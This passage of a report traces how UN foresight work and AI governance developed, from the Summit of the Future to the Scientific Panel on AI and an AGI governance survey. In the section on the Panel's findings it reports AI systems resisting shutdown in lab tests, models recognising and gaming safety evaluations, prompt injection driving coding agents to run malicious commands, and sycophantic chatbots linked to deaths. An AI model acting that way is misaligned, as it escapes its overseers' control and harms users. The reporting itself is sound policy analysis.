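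The World Futures Studies Federation, an academic body with consultative status at the UN since 1987, joined later, sending written suggestions for the summit's main text in late 2023. According to the Federation's *United Nations Civil Society Conference (2024UNCSC) in Nairobi, Kenya* (2024), about 3,600 people from 2,750 organizations came to the preparatory conference in May 2024. At the conference, two of the Federation's delegates proposed replacing the UN with a "United Humanity Organization", an idea governments did not pursue.

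In March 2024 the World Federalist Movement-Institute for Global Policy and its partners started a coalition whose demands included an envoy. They described the UN's announcement that October as a huge boost for their proposal. But Guterres had already proposed an envoy by 2021, when the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD), a Canadian think tank, reported that he intended to appoint one. The coalition may have helped keep governments from dropping the idea during the negotiations.

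### What governments adopted

At the Summit of the Future in New York on 22 and 23 September 2024, governments adopted the Pact for the Future, a long list of shared commitments, with two annexes: the Declaration on Future Generations and the Global Digital Compact, which covers AI. Russia tried to amend the Pact on the day of its adoption. The Assembly voted 143 to 7, with 15 abstentions, not to consider the amendment, then adopted the Pact without a vote. In COPUOS, the UN's space committee, an objection like Russia's could have blocked the whole document.

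| Element | What happened to it | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summit of the Future | Governments held it in 2024, a year later than Guterres had proposed | Finished; governments will review the Declaration in 2028 |
| UN Futures Lab | Guterres's office set it up in 2023 | Operating, but dependent on donors |
| Foresight and risk report | Guterres's office published the first in July 2025, based on an opinion survey | Second promised by December 2026 |
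| Envoy for future generations | Governments "took note" of the proposal | On hold, with no budget |
| Trusteeship Council as a foresight body | Governments did not amend the Charter | Unchanged and inactive |

The Trusteeship Council supervised territories on their way to independence and stopped work in 1994, when the last of them, Palau, became independent. Turning it into a forum on the future would mean amending the Charter, which requires the approval of two-thirds of member states, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. In 2005 world leaders agreed that the Charter's chapter on the Council should be deleted, but it is still there. Governments that had not removed an inactive body were unlikely to give it new powers.

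Governments contested every sentence of the Declaration for months, according to the Stimson Center's *Who Could Be the Special Envoy for Future Generations?* (2024). One issue was whether future people have rights. Some legal experts wanted stronger language based on rights, according to Eco-Business' *The United Nations wants to appoint a special envoy for future generations*, but governments wrote mainly about "needs and interests". If future people had a right to a stable climate, an official or a court might enforce it for them, but if they have only an interest in one, a government can decide that this year's fuel prices matter more.

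Two earlier international agreements addressed future generations. Governments promised in the 1992 climate convention to protect the climate for present and future generations, and a UNESCO declaration followed in 1997. UN officials have nonetheless presented the Declaration as the first international agreement to protect the interests of future generations, and Tilbury (2026), in *Future Generations in Global Governance*, repeats this. The Declaration was new in that the General Assembly, where every member state sits, adopted a whole declaration on the subject and set a date for checking progress. The Blavatnik School of Government at Oxford had proposed a UN forum, alongside the envoy, where countries could compare their efforts. Governments agreed only to a high-level meeting in 2028.

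Tilbury, a former commissioner for future generations in Gibraltar, contrasts the UN's slow progress with the European Union's. In March 2026 the European Commission adopted a strategy on fairness between generations, which it described as its contribution to the Pact. The strategy makes screening for effects on young people part of the Commission's normal rules for drafting policy. The Declaration probably played only a small part in this, since Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, had promised a commissioner for the subject in July 2024, two months before the summit.

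### An envoy without a budget

Two weeks after the summit, Guy Ryder, the UN's under-secretary-general for policy, said in Hamburg that Guterres would appoint the envoy "in the coming weeks". The World Future Council, in *Future Generations*, welcomed the news as a key outcome of the summit. More than two years later there is no envoy. Tilbury reports that a budget committee of member states declined to pay for the post in June 2025, and that the proposed budget for 2026 left it out. UN staff had finished the terms of reference and a budget proposal by July 2025. The UN's official progress page, *Paragraph 32(a)*, lists the appointment as "temporarily on hold" because of the UN's finances and ongoing reforms.

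Those reforms are called UN80, after the UN's 80th anniversary. They began in 2025 as an effort to save money, and UN News' *United Nations revises 2026 regular budget proposal* (2025) reports a first round of cuts of more than $500 million. By March 2026 the UN had cut about 20% of its administrative budget, according to Devex's *UN cuts deepen debate over reform and relevance*, and Guterres was warning of "imminent financial collapse" because the United States had not paid its dues. The Dag Hammarskjöld Foundation (2026) reports that the United States later offered to pay a significant portion of its 2026 dues if Guterres carried out nine "quick win" reforms.

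The cuts explain why the envoy is on hold, but governments were already lukewarm in September 2024, before UN80 began. In that month's Declaration they only "took note" of the proposal, which in UN drafting means neither approval nor disapproval. One small office would also make little difference to savings of $500 million. The post seems to have been an easy cut because no important government had committed to it.

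*A UN Champion for Future Generations Cannot Wait*, an appeal by the School of International Futures, suggests that charitable foundations pay for the envoy, which would avoid the budget problem. *How a Special Envoy for Future Generations Could Help Rescue UN80*, published by the United Nations University, suggests that the envoy could push the reforms beyond short-term fixes. Both pieces express the hope that someone outside the ordinary bargaining can change its direction. But an envoy whom governments had declined to fund would depend on private donors and have less authority with ministers.

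Jamaica and the Netherlands, which led the negotiations on the Declaration, have also formed a group of governments that presses for action on it. Guterres's office has the task of setting up a network of officials across the UN who are responsible for future generations, and planned the network's first meeting for early 2026. Tilbury thinks routine arrangements like these change an institution more than a prominent envoy does, though she says it is not yet clear whether these ones are strong enough.

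### The lab and the risk report

Guterres's executive office created the Futures Lab in 2023 to help UN staff and governments use foresight. Its staff work in New York, Geneva and other cities, and are in effect employed by the UN's project services office. They train officials, publish guides and run a foresight community that grew out of the UN's earlier network.

The lab's funding is precarious. UN Futures Lab (2024), a planning document for 2025, requests about $1.88 million for the year, including $1.55 million for staff. It mentions a contribution from Spain, but according to its table of risks, "there are currently no donors" to the lab's central team. The table gives the likelihood of this as "unlikely" and its impact as "extreme". The lab was still operating that December, when one of its staff spoke at an event of the Association of Professional Futurists. The association credits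 the UN with "the world's largest government foresight effort in history", meaning the consultations behind the Sustainable Development Goals. That stretches the word foresight, because the consultations were mainly about agreeing on targets rather than exploring different futures.

The first UN Global Risk Report came out in July 2025. More than 1,100 people in 136 countries rated 28 risks by importance and by how well international institutions were prepared for them. According to IISD, they thought AI and other new technologies were the risk most likely to materialise between 2025 and 2031, followed by a pandemic in the 2030s and an event in space in the 2040s. Such a survey can show officials which dangers people worry about and where they expect institutions to fail, but not how large the dangers are, as a scientific assessment might. It also doesn't give governments evidence they have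 agreed to accept. The report ends with four scenarios, from breakdown to breakthrough.

Guterres promised a team to deal with false information, procedures for responding to large global shocks, and a second report by December 2026. The first two concern how the UN works, and he could order them without asking governments.

### At the edge of decisions

The most common criticism of foresight units is that they produce interesting work that decision-makers ignore. Maharjan (2026) writes in a policy brief for the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs that foresight "remains at the periphery" in most governments. Foresight teams look decades ahead, while ministries work to annual budgets and elections a few years apart. Scenarios go unused unless someone has the job of working them into the budget.

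The lab's staff list as a risk that their products will be "left at the research and understanding level", and rate this as possible, with major consequences. Yet most of their targets for 2025 counted output: 40 tools instead of 30, 3,000 members of the foresight community instead of 2,250, and 15 published scans of emerging issues instead of three. The lab could meet almost all of these without changing any decision. It also planned to evaluate how far its work led to changed behaviour or new policies, using figures, case studies, interviews and focus groups.

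The lab and the OECD held a 75-minute discussion of foresight at UN headquarters on 21 September 2024, the day before governments adopted the Pact at the summit, according to the United Nations' *Futures Thinking and Strategic Foresight to Safeguard Future Generations* (2024). Ryder and government representatives spoke. Diplomats had already been negotiating the text for months, so the discussion could promote foresight but had almost no chance of changing the Pact.

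UN staff have two replies. Maharjan's is to move foresight closer to decision-makers. He recommends giving each government's foresight lead a senior mandate, a place in planning and budget procedures, and a small core team, typically 6 to 15 people, with permanent funding. This would address the cause he identifies, but no one has shown that organizations with well-placed foresight make "demonstrably better" choices, as he claims. The School of International Futures found little evidence of such effects in 2021, and his examples, such as Singapore and Finland, mostly show that governments have set up foresight units.

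The other reply is that taking part in foresight changes people, whatever happens to the report. *Principles for building a culture of organizational foresight*, by Jabbour, Balcom Raleigh and colleagues, describes an 18-month exercise at the UN Environment Programme. Organisers asked hundreds of experts for signs of change, grouped 1,256 emerging issues and 280 weaker signals, and held workshops in six regions and with young people. About 1,500 people took part. The resulting report, *Navigating New Horizons*, appeared in time to contribute to the Summit of the Future, and the paper concludes that participants found the process itself meaningful. That may well be right, and a search for policy changes would miss this benefit. But some of the paper's authors ran the exercise, and they say they were reflecting on their method, not judging what worked. They also identify no decision at the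 summit that the exercise changed.

Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, which will test how well these arrangements last. Governments had not yet chosen his successor when the Assembly's new session opened in September, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *High-Level Week Is Over, Now the Real Work Begins* (2026). The Futures Lab and the risk report exist because Guterres wanted them, and the next Secretary-General can drop either without a vote. The Declaration and its 2028 review will remain after he leaves because governments adopted them.

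## From advisory body to scientific panel: how AI reached the UN agenda

At the Summit of the Future in September 2024, governments only "took note" of the envoy for future generations, who still has no budget. The same day, they adopted the Global Digital Compact, in which they committed to creating a scientific panel on AI. Within 17 months the panel had 40 members and a mandate from the General Assembly.

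Here, a senior official appoints a group of experts, the group recommends a new body, and governments negotiate over whether to create it and what it may do. Because no government has to accept the group's advice, its members can write freely, but their recommendation has no force until governments adopt it, and by then the group's work is over.

| Date | Step | Who acted |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | The Roadmap for Digital Cooperation proposes an advisory body on AI | Secretary-General |
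| October 2023 | High-level Advisory Body on AI begins work | Secretary-General |
| September 2024 | Advisory Body's final report | Advisers |
| 22 September 2024 | Global Digital Compact: commitment to a panel and a dialogue | Governments |
| 26 August 2025 | Resolution 79/325 establishes both | General Assembly |
| 12 February 2026 | Appointment of the Panel's 40 members | General Assembly |
| 1 July 2026 | Panel's preliminary report | Panel |
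| 6–7 July 2026 | First Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva | Governments and others |
| 3–4 May 2027 | Second Dialogue, planned for New York | Governments and others |

### Three years between proposal and appointment

The Roadmap was António Guterres's plan for how the UN should deal with digital technology. The United Nations' *Artificial Intelligence*, a one-page summary of the Roadmap's AI section, lists three jobs for the proposed advisory body: helping countries build the capacity to develop and use AI, bringing more of them into global discussions, and using AI to advance the UN's development goals. The list does not include assessing the science or anything resembling AGI.

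Guterres didn't appoint the body until October 2023. By then ChatGPT had reached 100 million users within two months of its release, and AI had become a subject for heads of government. He asked the advisers to recommend how to govern AI internationally, a much broader task than the one in the 2020 plan. The dates suggest that chatbots did more than the Roadmap to get the advisers appointed, though the Roadmap meant that he had a proposal ready.

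The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit founded in 2014 that works on the risks of powerful technologies, claims a part in the advisory body's origins. Its *Global AI governance at the UN* says that the UN invited the Institute to "co-champion" the Roadmap's AI work with Finland, France, UNESCO and two UN offices, and that this group recommended the advisory body. The three purposes it lists match the UN's one-page summary almost word for word. But *Recommendations for the AI Impact Summit* (Bello, 2026), written for the Institute, dates the appointment as co-champion to 2021. If that's right, the Institute did not originate the proposal, which Guterres had already published, though it may have helped keep the idea alive until 2023.

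The Institute also lobbied on the Compact. It gathered 41 people from 25 organizations to advise on the text, and its own feedback stressed four issues: identifying and reducing risks, partnership on technology, shared benefits, and "loyalty". The Compact's AI section includes the first three in some form but doesn't address loyalty. Many other groups were also asking for those three, so their inclusion is weak evidence of the Institute's influence.

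### Earlier versions of an "IPCC for AI"

The advisory body and the scientific panel have different origins. Researchers at Cambridge and Oxford who study existential risk and AI governance had proposed an "Intergovernmental Panel on AI" to an earlier group of UN advisers, which Guterres set up in July 2018 under Melinda Gates and Jack Ma. In *UN High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation*, Kemp, Cihon and colleagues wanted the proposed panel to measure and forecast AI's progress, with a full assessment every three years and quick reports on urgent questions. They were thinking partly of something close to AGI, an AI system that performs as well as an average human on most cognitive tests and economically relevant tasks, and warned that it could do catastrophic damage if its values did not match society's.

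Canada and France had already announced an International Panel on AI, also with the IPCC in mind. Kemp and colleagues welcomed it and hoped it would later become truly intergovernmental and cover weapons, but it did neither. Canada and France launched it in June 2020 as the Global Partnership on AI, with 15 founding members and a secretariat at the OECD. China was not a member. Its expert groups produced reports on particular projects, but no regular assessment of the whole field that governments came to rely on. In 2024 the Partnership merged into the OECD's own AI work.

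The third attempt went better. After the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the British government commissioned what became the International AI Safety Report. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and one of the founders of modern machine learning, chaired it. Experts nominated by about 30 countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD advised the writers, who had the final say on its content. An interim version came out in May 2024.

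By the time the UN's advisers finished, a serious scientific assessment of advanced AI already existed, so a UN panel needed a different justification.

### Seven recommendations

The case for a UN role in AI governance rested largely on a count of who had joined existing initiatives. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), by the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, compares membership of seven prominent AI initiatives from outside the UN, including the Bletchley Declaration and the Global Partnership on AI. Only Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States had joined all seven. Another 118 countries had joined none, including 48 of the 54 states in the UN's African group. All 29 states in its Western group had joined at least one.

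The advisers had also held 18 discussions of particular subjects with more than 500 experts and received more than 250 written submissions. Their report represents a "majority consensus", so no member had to agree with every point. It makes seven recommendations.

| Advisory Body | What governments adopted |
|---|---|
| Scientific panel with an annual report, quarterly digests on AI for development, and extra reports on new risks | A panel with one annual report, plus thematic briefs when it thinks them necessary |
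| Policy dialogue twice a year, where states could voluntarily share serious AI incidents | A dialogue once a year, for up to two days, with no mention of incidents |
| Exchange for AI standards | A call on standards organizations to collaborate |
| Network of training centres, with computing power and data | Encouragement of partnerships and use of existing UN arrangements |
| Global fund for AI | A request that the Secretary-General suggest "innovative voluntary financing options" |
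| Global framework for AI training data | A working group on data governance in general |
| AI office in the UN Secretariat | A request for a proposal for an office on digital technology |

The right-hand column comes from the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* and the resolution that followed. Governments created two new bodies, one to write reports and one to hold meetings. They replaced the proposed fund, which would have cost the most, with a request for ideas. The UN created the office, as the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, but built it on the staff of Guterres's existing technology envoy.

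The final report can't have had much influence on the Compact, because it came out in the same month, after diplomats had been negotiating for months. The advisers had more influence through their interim report and their regular briefings for governments. The Compact also cites their proposal for a fund by name, so there is a documented link. Governments might well have created a panel without them, since Canada, France and Britain had already pursued versions of the idea. But the advisers gave most of the UN's members a reason to want one by pointing out that they had been left out of other international efforts on AI.

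The advisory body didn't ask for an agency with power over AI companies. Its report says that building institutions on a larger scale is difficult in practice, but that this calculation may change "if or when risks become more acute". A stronger body might then take on functions such as monitoring, verification, enforcement and emergency response. The members also say they don't know whether the utopian or the dystopian predictions about AI are likelier, so they kept to near-term opportunities and risks. That made the report easier to adopt, but it left out the question that interests people who worry about AGI.

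### Writing the terms

Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations over the details. Consultations began on 17 January 2025, according to the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue* page. Diplomats went through the first full draft five times in April and May, and the fourth revision came out on 17 July.

One small change shows how the Compact constrained negotiators. In the Compact, governments had promised a panel "with balanced geographic representation" and "evidence-based" assessments. Both phrases were missing from the opening paragraph on the Panel in a draft that the United Nations (2025) circulated in early June, but they were back in the next version. Delegates have a strong argument for restoring wording that world leaders have already agreed on.

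The Assembly set out the result in the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), better known as resolution 79/325:

- The Panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General recommends the list after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them.
- No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and none may work for the UN. Candidates must disclose conflicts of interest.
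- The Panel synthesises existing research in one annual report, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive".
- Both the Panel and the Dialogue deal only with non-military AI.
- The UN supports them within existing resources, and donors may contribute if the contributions are public.

Unlike the IPCC, the Scientific Panel, which people call an "IPCC for AI", publishes its reports without government approval. This makes it much faster than the IPCC, but it also means that no government has committed itself to the findings.

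The military exclusion could matter a great deal for AGI because a system that can do most cognitive work would be useful to an army as well as a hospital, and the same company might sell it to both. Guterres similarly told delegates in Geneva that the line between civilian and military use does not hold for AI.

### How the powers voted

On 26 August 2025 the Assembly adopted the AI resolution without a vote. The United States could have requested one, as it did at the same meeting for a routine text on cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics. It cast the only vote against that text.

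The UN press summary of that meeting, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, records what other delegations expected from the Panel. Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 and China (G77), the bloc of developing countries, said the group had shown "considerable flexibility" in the negotiations but had not given up its priorities, above all help with building capacity. Denmark, speaking for the European Union, stressed the Panel's scientific independence.

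Six months later, the United States objected to the list of members. *UN General Assembly Appoints 40-Member Scientific Panel on AI After Recorded Vote*, from the news aggregator Particle, reports that Guterres chose his 40 nominees from more than 2,600 candidates, whom three UN bodies had reviewed. On 12 February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote on the list. Its delegate called the Panel and the Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", and told the UN not to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. The complaint is odd because the Panel is not allowed even to recommend policy, but it makes more sense as a warning about what might come next.

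| Position on 12 February 2026 | Countries |
|---|---|
| In favour (117) | Includes China, Russia, and American allies in Europe and Asia |
| Against (2) | United States, Paraguay |
| Abstained (2) | Tunisia, Ukraine |
| Did not vote (72) | The rest of the Assembly's 193 members |

According to the United Nations' official summary, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to the Russian nominee, who it said managed a leading state-owned bank. Uruguay, speaking for the G77 and China, regretted that anyone had called a vote. China wanted the Panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". Britain urged the new members to agree on how they would weigh evidence and settle disagreements, and to publish those procedures.

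The American objection did not change the outcome of the vote, but it may still matter. The Panel reports that about 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters is in the United States and another 15% is in China. These two countries build nearly all the leading models. The United States opposes the Panel, while China supports it mainly as a way to help developing countries catch up. Two American academics still sit on the Panel, as do two experts from China.

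### What the Panel found

The members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as co-chairs. They published a preliminary report on 1 July, five days before the Geneva meeting. Ressa told reporters at the United Nations that they had written it in about a month and a half. It covers seven domains:

- AI science and its likely direction
- uses in science, health, education and agriculture
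- the economy
- security and the environment
- human rights, information and democracy
- culture, individual autonomy and child safety
- management, governance and reliability

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) warns that there are "no scientific guarantees" that AI agents, systems that plan and act towards a goal with little supervision, will follow their instructions, and that there is growing evidence that some already don't. In laboratory tests, AI systems have violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Models also increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, so a model might behave well in the test and differently afterwards. The panel therefore concludes that the systems under evaluation can manipulate existing safety evaluations. Companies also design most of the tests of their own models, and government experts mainly see the data that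 companies choose to share.

Researchers set up the shutdown cases in laboratories, so the cases show that such behaviour can happen, but not how often it happens in ordinary use. Separately, attackers who hid instructions in documents or code got widely used AI coding agents to run malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts.

The findings on harm are less speculative. The members link sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with and flatter their users, to severe mental health incidents and deaths. In one case, a 14-year-old boy killed himself after a companion chatbot encouraged him to "come home" to it. The members also cite an estimate that people have turned images of 1.2 million children in 11 countries into sexual deepfakes. The evidence on work is mixed. Employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI fell by roughly 15% relative to others, while Danish data showed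 almost no effect on employment, hours or wages.

The members call the central difficulty an "evidence dilemma". Governments need evidence before they act, but it may arrive too late to be useful. For example, the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions that experts wrote to be hard for AI, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. Ressa said the report's numbers ran only to May, which already felt like a while ago.

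AGI hardly comes up in the general account. The members' opening definition of AI mentions it only as something the term "sometimes even" covers. Some members resisted discussing AGI at all, a dispute that was part of the campaign for an Assembly session on the subject.

### The rule against advice

At the launch, an Al Jazeera reporter asked why the Panel had not recommended an international body to examine new models before release. Bengio answered that making recommendations was not the Panel's role. He said that proposing policies would politicise its work and damage its ability to provide evidence. Ressa thought this restriction made the report "usable in Washington and Beijing and Manila".

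They have a point, because a government that dislikes a proposed inspectorate can reject a report that proposes one, including its findings. But the rule is hard to follow in practice. The Panel's members write that "legal incentives are needed" for companies to build safer systems, and that the global fund Guterres wants "may help" poorer countries. These are effectively recommendations, and fairly popular ones. The rule seems to stop the Panel only from making recommendations that a powerful government would object to.

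The Advisory Body's members answered to nobody, but they could list possible institutions and argue for some of them. Now that the Panel has replaced the Advisory Body as the UN's expert body on AI, no UN expert group has a standing mandate to recommend what governments should do.

The need for consensus also pushed the report towards caution. Ressa explained that 40 people from 37 countries do not drift towards the most alarming claim, because the most contested findings need the most evidence and negotiation. She called the result "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". The report is best read as a record of what a very mixed group would all broadly accept after six weeks.

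On 8 July, a week after the launch, Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and others published a response entitled "The UN scientific panel on AI's preliminary report does not establish its independence" (listed in Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, Brookings Institution briefing).

### Two assessments, one chair

Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the Panel, so governments now have two regular assessments of much the same evidence.

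| | Global Partnership on AI | International AI Safety Report | Scientific Panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Canada and France, 2020 | Britain, after the 2023 Bletchley summit | General Assembly, 2025 |
| Who takes part | 15 founding members | Experts, with advisers from about 30 countries | 40 experts, appointed by the Assembly |
| Subject | Responsible use of AI, through separate projects | Capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI |
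| Output | Project reports | Full reports in January 2025 and February 2026 | Annual report and briefs |

In July, Tanner and colleagues held a discussion among people who follow these meetings. Participants noticed that both reports covered job disruption, biological risks and cyberattacks, among other issues, and that both found gaps in how developers measure and reduce risks before release. The Panel's conclusions on control will therefore not surprise anyone who has read the Safety Report.

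More governments can be expected to listen to the Panel than to the Safety Report. A minister in Nairobi or Jakarta could dismiss the Safety Report as a British project, but would find it harder to dismiss a panel whose members include scientists from Burkina Faso, Uganda and Pakistan. The Panel also deals with subjects that matter more in those countries, such as farming forecasts, languages missing from AI systems, and access to computing power. But a report that has to cover agriculture, child safety and the labour market in six weeks can't say as much about the behaviour of the most advanced models, where AGI would first appear.

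Duplication is also a drawback, since both reports draw on the same small pool of specialists. But the Safety Report depends on a series of summits whose hosts and priorities change, while the Panel's mandate is fixed, so having both gives some protection if one is lost.

### What Geneva produced

The first Global Dialogue met on 6 and 7 July. The UN counted delegations from 163 countries. More than 60 ministers and 1,000 organizations took part, according to *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, from the civil society project CADE. Many of those governments had never had a seat at an international meeting on AI before.

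Its agenda had four themes: opportunities, the divide between countries with AI capacity and those without, safety, and human rights. The consultations beforehand drew over 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most others put safety first. The groups differed because they have different things at stake. A government with no large computing centre has to decide whether its hospitals and schools will be able to use advanced AI, but not how to control it.

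Guterres used the opening to press his own ideas. According to the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, a transcript of the session, he called for common baselines for the most advanced systems and common methods for checking their risks. He proposed a child safety pledge under which companies would test any system that children can reach, prevent sexual images of children, and connect a child in distress to a real person. He also promised to send the Assembly recommendations for the global fund, nearly two years after governments had asked for "options". By then, more than 20 countries had nominated centres for a network to build AI capacity, which he could launch himself, as he had the Futures Lab.

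Governments adopted none of this in Geneva, because the Dialogue has no power to adopt anything. What came out was a summary that the two co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, wrote in their own names. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* gives the four areas where they saw convergence:

1. AI holds great promise for development if its opportunities are weighed against its risks and countries build capacity as well as access.
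2. Divides in computing power, data and skills still shape which countries benefit.
3. Human rights, and children's safety in particular, must count throughout the life of an AI system.
4. No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to meet.

Few governments, if any, would disagree with any of these four points. The points omit the Panel's warning to the delegates that nobody can guarantee control of the most advanced systems. Some participants in the Brookings discussion thought the Panel's report had at least moved the UN's conversation beyond capacity-building into safety, while others found the meeting abstract.

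Neither the United States nor China is relying on the Dialogue. The United States sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, who spoke about adoption and economic growth. It has been building its own group of countries through Pax Silica, an initiative to secure supplies of chips and minerals, and 34 other countries signed its statement on AI in June. China was friendlier at the UN but is also setting up a rival venue, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which it plans to base in Shanghai. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the organization.

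### New York, May 2027

In October 2026 the Assembly's president appointed the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea to co-chair the next session. The resolution requires them to do more than summarise the discussion. They must consult governments and agree "common understandings" on the priorities for international AI governance, which will feed into a review of the whole Compact during the Assembly session that opens in September 2027. This will be the first time governments as a group have to endorse something about AI that goes beyond the 2024 text.

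The Panel plans to deliver its first full report to that meeting and to publish briefs on the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of existing rules before then. It has also addressed AI agents in a separate brief.

At the 2027 review the Assembly may also decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue. The current Panel members' terms run to February 2029. The resolution calls for a Dialogue every year but names hosts only for 2026 and 2027, and participants in the Brookings discussion read this as a mandate for just one more meeting. American opposition alone can't end either body, because a majority can outvote it, as 117 countries did in February 2026. But winning a vote doesn't secure funding for staff, and the Panel relies on existing UN resources and donations while the UN is cutting posts and programmes.

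## The campaign for a General Assembly session on AGI

The Scientific Panel and the Geneva Dialogue deal with AI as a whole. Since 2024 the Millennium Project, which had earlier surveyed futurists about "Our Common Agenda", has called for a special session of the General Assembly on AGI alone. This campaign is the most direct attempt by a foresight organization to put AGI on the UN's agenda.

The Project did its own study of AGI, turned the results into a request, and found eminent people with UN connections to endorse and deliver it. A small organization can start this way without an invitation from a government or the Secretary-General. But neither futurists nor former officials can propose an agenda item, so a government eventually has to do so.

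### Fifty-five leaders and 22 questions

According to the Millennium Project's *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence*, the study had three phases, which covered the issues, what to do about them, and how things might turn out. The Millennium Project's *Future AI* (2026) acknowledges the Dubai Future Foundation and the Future of Life Institute for funding the first phase.

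In August 2023 the Millennium Project published the views of 55 AI leaders from the United States, China, Britain, the European Union, Canada and Russia on 22 questions about AGI, including its values, control and governance. The Project explained in the report that it had interviewed some of the leaders, received written answers from others, and taken the views of the rest from their online statements. The Project's press release that month, *Global cooperation urgently needed to govern risks of advanced AI* (2023), correctly described the material as a mixture of interviews and collected insights.

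Later descriptions of the study were less precise. The publisher's page for the book of the study, *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence* (Glenn, 2025), names Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Bill Gates among the 55. The Millennium Project's August 2026 press release refers to "interviews with 55 leading AI thinkers" (Millennium Project, 2026). Public statements are a reasonable source for a list of issues, which was the purpose of the first phase, but people who never saw the questions have not endorsed the list or anything the Project later built on it.

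### What the survey found

The Project's staff turned these views into 41 possible requirements for governing AGI and five models of a global system. Participants rated them between 15 November and 31 December 2023 in a Real-Time Delphi, the kind of online survey the Project had run on Guterres's proposals. For this survey, AGI meant a general-purpose AI that can learn, edit its own code, and act on its own to solve new problems at least as well as people can.

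The Millennium Project usually says that 335 people from 65 countries took part, but its *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024) shows that this is roughly the number who signed in. Of the 338 people who did, 229 gave at least one answer. Among those who stated their gender, 76% were men. The publisher's page for Glenn's book lists 47 countries for the rating panel, perhaps because it leaves out people who signed in without answering.

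Participants scored each requirement up to 10. A selection shows the pattern:

| Possible requirement | Share giving it 9 or 10 |
|---|---|
| An AGI cannot disable the off-switch that humans control | 75% |
| An AGI always identifies itself as AI | 74% |
| People and automatic systems can turn an AGI off when it breaks the rules | 70% |
| The UN agency can address and deter AGI arms races | 66% |
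| Developers prove safety before the UN certifies a national licence | 57% |
| Authorised outsiders make unannounced inspections | 47% |
| The UN agency has random access to AGI code | 40% |
| The UN agency can cut off chips or electricity to serious repeat offenders | 38% |
| Every AGI contains UN governance software | 33% |
| The UN agency learns from the verification of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons treaties | 28% |

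Most participants strongly wanted people to be able to switch AGI off, but far fewer felt as strongly that outsiders should be able to check on it. This is awkward for a campaign aimed at the UN, because engineers can build an off-switch without a treaty, but international inspectors need governments to admit them.

The five governance models scored much closer together:

| Model | Share rating its effectiveness high or very high |
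|---|---|
| A body of governments, companies, academics and non-governmental organizations, which uses narrow AI systems to apply the requirements | 51% |
| A UN AGI agency that leaves some tasks to other international bodies | 47% |
| An AGI that nobody owns, emerging from the work of many developers | 45% |
| The most powerful AI chips in a few internationally supervised centres, with equal access for treaty members | 42% |
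| A UN AI agency with separate divisions for narrow AI and AGI | 41% |

Fewer than half the participants thought a UN agency would be highly effective. An AGI that nobody owns, which is close to the opposite idea, scored only two points lower than the leading version of the agency. Even if all 229 participants had rated every model, the gap between 51% and 47% would be about nine people.

### What a self-selected panel can show

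The Millennium Project's local groups recruited many of the participants, and the Project also published an open call, *AGI global governance Real-Time Delphi* (2023). Another call, *Invitation to participate in AGI global governance*, appeared on a forum for effective altruists, many of whom worry about AI. This second call told readers to answer only the questions they felt comfortable with. People who volunteer for a survey on how the UN should govern AGI are probably more likely than other experts to think that AGI is coming soon and that the UN matters.

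The questions also assumed part of the answer. One asked which design concepts to include "for a UN AGI Agency", so a participant who wanted no such agency could only say so in a comment. One participant commented that they believed more in private competition than in public regulation, and asked who would regulate the regulators.

The number of people behind each percentage is also unclear. The 229 participants gave 2,109 answers, including comments, or about nine each, though there were 46 items to rate. Unless the Project counted a whole group of ratings as one answer, most people skipped most of the items.

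The survey therefore can't show how much support any measure has among AI researchers, diplomats or the public. It also can't show that a measure would work, since nobody has experience of governing an AGI. What it can do is collect ideas and objections, and these don't depend on who the participants were. The comments are the most useful part of the study:

- An off-switch could become a target for attackers, or someone could trigger it by mistake. It might be safer to switch off separate modules.
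- "Safety" is too vague to prove. Regulators could begin with a few forbidden behaviours, such as copying itself or advising terrorists on biological weapons, and demand formal proof that a system will avoid them.
- Nobody can audit training data that may run to trillions of tokens, the fragments of text that models learn from.
- Compulsory registration would drive developers into secrecy. Governments could instead offer early access to the best chips to developers who accept monitoring.

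For the third phase, five authors wrote scenarios for 2035, ranging from failure to success. They were the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, Bulgaria's AI representative to UNESCO Mariana Todorova, the writers David Wood and José Cordeiro, and Jerome Glenn, who runs the Project. The Millennium Project (2024) announced first drafts in July 2024, and the final versions came out in August 2026. In South Africa in the early 1990s, scenarios gave political rivals a shared picture to argue about. The AGI scenarios did not have that advantage, because the five authors were already allies and no government took part.

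### The letter and the former presidents

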